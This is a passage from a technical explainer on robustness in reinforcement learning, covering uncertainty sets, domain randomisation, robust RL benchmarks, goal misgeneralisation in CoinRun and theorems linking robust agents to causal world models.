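Hidaoui and colleagues warn that their smoothness assumption may fail for families of tasks with abrupt changes in structure, and the chain of factories is such a family. Without discounting, the distance between two factories is only 0.034, because their transitions are identical and their rewards never differ by more than that. Yet an ordinary recipe with the first factory's code earns 1 in the first factory and nothing in the second if the second's code has a different opening. The smoothness constant L must therefore be at least 29.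 A constant of that size satisfies the assumption, but the bound then allows a shortfall of 2 in an episode whose total reward cannot exceed 1. The bound is useful only if the agent has already trained in the test factory itself, which is one of 563 trillion.

A policy that earned the full reward in just two of these factories would work in all of them, because only the master recipe succeeds in both. Finding a policy with a small ε_train is the hard part, and the bound assumes this has already been done.

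## What if the test environment changes in a way nobody assumed?

A bound based on the distance to the nearest training task is useful only if you know that distance, and the training data do not contain it. Suppose the agent knows everything about the factory machine in its training hall. The owner will next move the machine either to another cool hall, where Fast is still safe, or to the hot hall, where each Fast step breaks it with probability 0.1. Careful is safe in both halls.

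The training samples are the same whichever hall comes next, so a learner chooses Fast with the same probability u in either case. Fast falls short of the best value by 2.74 in the hot hall, and Careful falls short by 2 in the cool one. The expected shortfall is 2.74u in the hot hall and 2(1 − u) in the cool one. At u = 0.42 both are about 1.16, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller expected shortfall in both halls, even if it switches between the settings during use.

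The same argument applies to any two possible test environments that fit the training data equally well and require different actions. If every policy's shortfalls in the two environments add up to at least g, any algorithm has an expected shortfall of at least g/2 in one of them, no matter how many training samples it uses. Each time the agent samples Fast, it gets a little evidence about the breakdown rate in the hall it is in, but samples from the training hall give no evidence about which hall comes next.

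A generative model of the training environment solved the problem of the red and green buttons, but it doesn't help here because the missing facts are about the test environment.

An uncertainty set must therefore come from outside the training data. If Careful is known to be safe, robust planning selects Fast when the set allows Fast a breakdown rate of up to 2 percent, and Careful when it allows up to 3 percent. Theorists usually leave the choice of set to the user. Lu and colleagues call the set "pre-specified", and He and colleagues' algorithm takes its radius as an input.

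### Allowing for estimation error and for change

Part of the radius can be calculated from training data, because the bound that Strehl and colleagues use limits the agent's estimation error. For the factory machine, this bound gives a radius of 0.05 after 1,000 samples of each action in each state.

A radius set this way protects only against estimation error. Suppose the agent allows only for errors in its estimate for Fast. With 1,000 samples, the radius is 0.05, or 5 percent. This is above the breakdown rate of 2.8 percent at which Careful becomes the better setting, so the agent chooses Careful. With more than about 3,300 samples, the radius falls below 2.8 percent and the agent chooses Fast. Fast is the right choice for the training hall, but if the machine then moves to the hot hall, the additional data have made the policy worse by 2.74.

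The designer can also allow for a change in the environment by adding the largest possible change to the radius, so that the set contains the test environment. If the breakdown rate can change by 0.1, the total radius is 0.15 after 1,000 samples and never falls below 0.1.

### How to choose the allowance for change

One guide is how much the environment has varied in the past. Suppose a factory has measured Fast's breakdown rate in 19 halls, and the next hall is a random draw from the same source. The chance that its breakdown rate will be higher than all 19 is 1 in 20, so the highest rate seen so far is an upper limit with 95 percent confidence. The 95 percent confidence no longer holds if the next hall is unlike the others, such as being the first in a tropical country.

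Where such records don't exist, engineers rely on judgement. Robotics researchers often use domain randomisation, in which a simulator randomly picks physical properties such as mass and friction from chosen ranges at the start of each training episode. *RobustRLlib*, a benchmark by Chen, Hu and colleagues (October 2026), took the training ranges for its most advanced robot tasks from an earlier humanoid robot project.

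*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) states the usual expectation that the policy will work if the training ranges include the true properties of the test environment. Success isn't guaranteed, because the agent maximises its average value over the range. Suppose training draws Fast's breakdown rate evenly from 0 to 4 percent. Always choosing Fast then has an average value of 8.54, while Careful is worth 8, so the agent prefers Fast. But in a hall with a rate of 4 percent, still within the range, Fast is worth 7.35. A robust agent with the same range would choose Careful.

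Choosing very wide ranges to be safe can also make a policy cautious and worse under ordinary conditions, according to *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026). For a walking humanoid robot, the typical error in forward speed was 0.35 meters per second with narrow ranges, 0.27 with wide ones and 0.20 with the ranges the researchers selected. They could find the best ranges only by comparing results, which requires a test that resembles the robot's eventual use.

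A few samples from the test environment can be more useful than any number of samples from training. If Fast runs for 107 steps in the new hall without a breakdown, the factory can rule out a breakdown rate above 2.8 percent with 95 percent confidence, so Fast is the right choice there. In the hot hall, a machine would almost certainly break during this trial, after about ten steps on average, which is not always acceptable.

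Using logs that someone else has already collected from the test environment avoids this danger. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) presents a method that learns from logs of a source environment and the target environment. Logs from the target environment describe it only as it was when they were recorded, so the researchers also tested their policies under further changes to the dynamics.

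### Robust algorithms outside their training range

No theorem covers how a robust policy performs outside its uncertainty set, so the evidence comes from experiments. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark of more than sixty tasks in which a program can disturb what the agent observes, what it does or how the environment responds. In a simulated running task, they added random noise to the observations or actions of two standard algorithms. Scores fell as the noise increased, particularly fast when the agents had trained without noise.

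Chen and colleagues tested 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms under 220 changes to simulated robots and vehicles. In most of the walking and running tasks, they changed gravity, body dimensions or motor strength by 10 percent at the mildest level and 40 percent at the most severe. They scored the algorithms on a scale where a random policy typically gets about 0 and a strong reference policy gets 100. Both groups scored lower as the changes grew, and the robust algorithms' lead over the standard ones shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe.

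The type of change an algorithm was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do best. An algorithm trained against disturbed observations also ranked first when the researchers disturbed the robot's actions. Training time may explain some of the differences, because this algorithm trained for about 5 million steps and the standard algorithm it builds on trained for 2 million. When several kinds of change occurred together, even the strongest algorithms scored less than half as much as under normal conditions.

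The size of a change was also a poor predictor of how much performance dropped. In a test of a robot policy that works from camera images, blur altered the images by only 13 percent but reduced performance to a third of normal. A brightness change about seven times as large had almost no effect. In an uncertainty set that measured distance in pixels, blur would count as the milder change.

Kim and Sreenath (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*. Their method, RAPO, trains a policy on simulators with different physical properties and gives more weight to those where the current policy does badly. A simulator in which the policy has value h gets a weight proportional to e^(−βh), where a larger β means more pessimism. With β = 0.5 and three simulators in which the policy has values of 10, 8 and 5, the weights are 6, 17 and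 77 percent. RAPO also makes the agent plan for worse next states than the simulators predict on average.

One of their tasks is to fly a drone so that a load hanging from it by a cable follows a set path. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 meters long. The researchers tested outside that range with a 0.5 kg load on a 1-meter cable and random forces up to twice as strong.

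| Algorithm | Path error within the training range | Path error outside it | Crashes outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard algorithm | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt, which trains on the worst outcomes | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL, which trains against an adversary | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

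The error figures leave out flights that crashed, so they understate the error of algorithms that crashed often. Kim and Sreenath base the crash rates on 20 episodes, so those are also rough. If none of 20 flights crashes, the true crash rate could still be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. The result suggests that preparing for some changes can help with larger changes of the same kind. The experiment did not test RAPO on a new kind of change, such as a cable that snaps.

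A policy can also keep its score in a new environment but get worse at something the score doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues had a robot arm open a drawer under 14 conditions outside the training ranges. Two methods each succeeded about 99.6 percent of the time. The one that used domain randomisation alone exceeded the limit on joint strain in every episode. The other, which also trained with a penalty for uncertain safety costs, stayed within the limit in 84 percent of episodes.

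### When the agent learns the wrong goal

Rewards can be ambiguous in the same way as transition probabilities. In CoinRun, the game used earlier to measure performance on new levels, the coin is always at the far right. An agent that has learned to reach the coin therefore earns the same reward in every training level as one that has learned to reach the right-hand end.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that were trained on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, then tested on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent remains competent in the new environment but appears to pursue a different reward. A drone that crashes with a heavier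 load has a different problem, because it can no longer do the task.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident. A later replication, also called *CoinRun* (2023), measured this baseline at 55.50 percent of levels. A standard agent trained with the coin at the end did only slightly better, collecting a randomly placed coin in 59.13 percent of levels.

An agent could not learn which of the two goals was right from more levels of the same kind, but when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it. Placing it at random in more levels helped further. With 2 percent of levels randomized, an agent that ignores the coin loses less than 1 percent of the total training reward if it still collects the coin in 55.5 percent of those levels. This agent would therefore count as nearly optimal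 under a PAC guarantee with ε set to 1 percent of the largest reward, even though it misses the coin in almost half of the test levels.

Training doesn't have to include every possible coin position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of the level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere. Limited variation worked less well in a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner, and agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

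If several goals fit the training data, the learning method determines which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, though its training did not define either choice as correct. Different parts of one agent can also learn different goals. In CoinRun, the part that estimates values gave its highest estimates to positions beside the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made that wall passable, the part that chooses actions moved the agent straight through it in all 114 trials in which the agent reached it.

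Another experiment shows that an agent can learn a wrong goal even when that goal doesn't fit the training data perfectly. The agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest gave a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, which delayed the reward without increasing it. The training rewards did distinguish keys from chests, but collecting keys worked well enough for the agent to learn it as a goal.

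The 2023 replication also describes an agent that kept learning in the test levels without seeing any rewards there, and then correctly pursued the coin. Data without rewards can show that the coin and the end of the level are no longer in the same place, but not which of the two earns the reward, so the method must rely on some further assumption to favor the coin.

### What an agent must know to handle many changes

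Moving the coin in a few levels separates two things that otherwise always occur together. A causal model describes what would happen if someone deliberately made such a change. A thermometer reads high in a hot hall, but pushing its needle up by hand does not heat the hall. A table of how often heat and high readings occur together does not by itself show which causes the other.

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes. They show that an observer could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions alone.

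For example, suppose an agent inspects parts and decides whether to ship them. Shipping a sound part earns 1, shipping a cracked part loses 4 and holding a part back earns 0, so shipping is worthwhile if the chance of a crack is below 20 percent. Parts crack by themselves with an unknown probability p. Someone now announces that they will deliberately crack a share q of all parts. The total chance of a crack becomes

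q + (1 − q)p.

An optimal agent stops shipping when this reaches 0.2. If it stops at q = 0.1, p must be 0.1/0.9, or about 11 percent. The observer can also test for causes. If heating the hall makes the agent more reluctant to ship but moving the thermometer's needle has no effect, the agent acts as though heat causes cracks and the thermometer is only an indicator.

The observer can also estimate p from an imperfect agent. If the agent can lose up to 0.05 per part compared with the best decision, it may stop shipping at any total chance between 19 and 21 percent, and the observer's estimate of p is off by about 1 percentage point. Richens and Everitt prove more generally that when the regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it, although the observer may miss weak causal links. They also prove the reverse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find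 decisions with low regret under these changes.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent knows which change has occurred, and its decisions are good under every mixture of a broad class of changes to single variables.
- The best decision depends on the environment, and the list of variables includes all common causes.
- The agent's decision does not affect the environment, other than through the reward.

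The last condition excludes Markov decision processes such as the factory machine, where choosing Fast can cause a breakdown. Jonathan Richens, Tom Everitt and two colleagues covered this kind of environment in a 2025 sequel, but they studied many goals in one fixed environment instead of many changes to the environment. They proved that an agent must have learned a model of the transition probabilities if it reliably achieves a wide range of goals that each take several steps. The model becomes more accurate as the agent fails less often and as the goals get longer. Another follow-up, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, extends the original claim to decisions that affect the environment.

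These theorems describe what a robust agent must have learned, but not how to learn it. If the training data fit several causal models that call for different decisions after a change, no agent can do well under all the changes without further information. That information can come from experiments, training environments that vary in the right way, or assumptions from someone who knows how the system works.

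An agent can use a causal model to plan for a change it has not identified. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats each possible change as an intervention on the model. The agent keeps a joint probability distribution over the current state and the change that has occurred, and updates this distribution from its observations. The paper proves that existing planning methods for partially observable environments still apply. In the factory, the agent could become more confident that the hall is hot each time a machine broke, but only if the designers had listed a hotter hall as a possible change.

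### Learning when no single model is right

Designers may leave the true environment off the list of possibilities the agent considers. Many learning guarantees, including Cohen and Hutter's for a pessimistic agent with a mentor, do not cover that case. Suppose an agent believes that Fast's breakdown rate is either 0 or 10 percent, but the true rate is 1 percent. After the first breakdown, the agent rules out 0 and becomes certain of 10 percent. It chooses Careful from then on, although Fast is worth 9.17 and Careful only 8. Because it never runs Fast again, it never collects the data that could expose the mistake.

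One remedy is to let each hypothesis be a set of environments. One hypothesis might be that Fast's breakdown rate always stays between 0 and 1 percent, and another that it stays between 0 and 10 percent. Within these limits, the rate may vary with the weather, the metal or anything else, and the agent doesn't need a formula for how it varies. At least one hypothesis is true as long as the rate never exceeds 10 percent.

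Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy develop a general theory of this kind in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). Each hypothesis assigns every decision a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. At each step, nature can choose any distribution from the set, and the choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent has to learn which hypothesis is true while it acts. In the robust Markov decision processes described earlier, the designer instead fixes one uncertainty set in advance.

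The agent's regret is how far its earnings fall short of the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis. If the factory replaces broken machines and Fast's rate stays between 0 and 1 percent, the agent should eventually earn about 9.17 per machine, the worst-case value of Fast within those limits. If the rate is always 0, Fast is worth 10, but the guarantee doesn't require the agent to do better than 9.17.

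Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds do not match, but they are close enough to determine which problems an agent can learn with regret that grows no faster than the number of steps raised to some power less than 1. Their results cover Markov decision processes with finitely many states but do not address how much computation the agent would need.

The bounds also require at least one of the hypotheses to be true. Broader hypotheses are more likely to be true, but they lower the value that the agent can guarantee. A hypothesis that allows any breakdown rate for both settings is certainly true, but in its worst case every machine breaks on the first step, so the agent can guarantee a value of at most 1.
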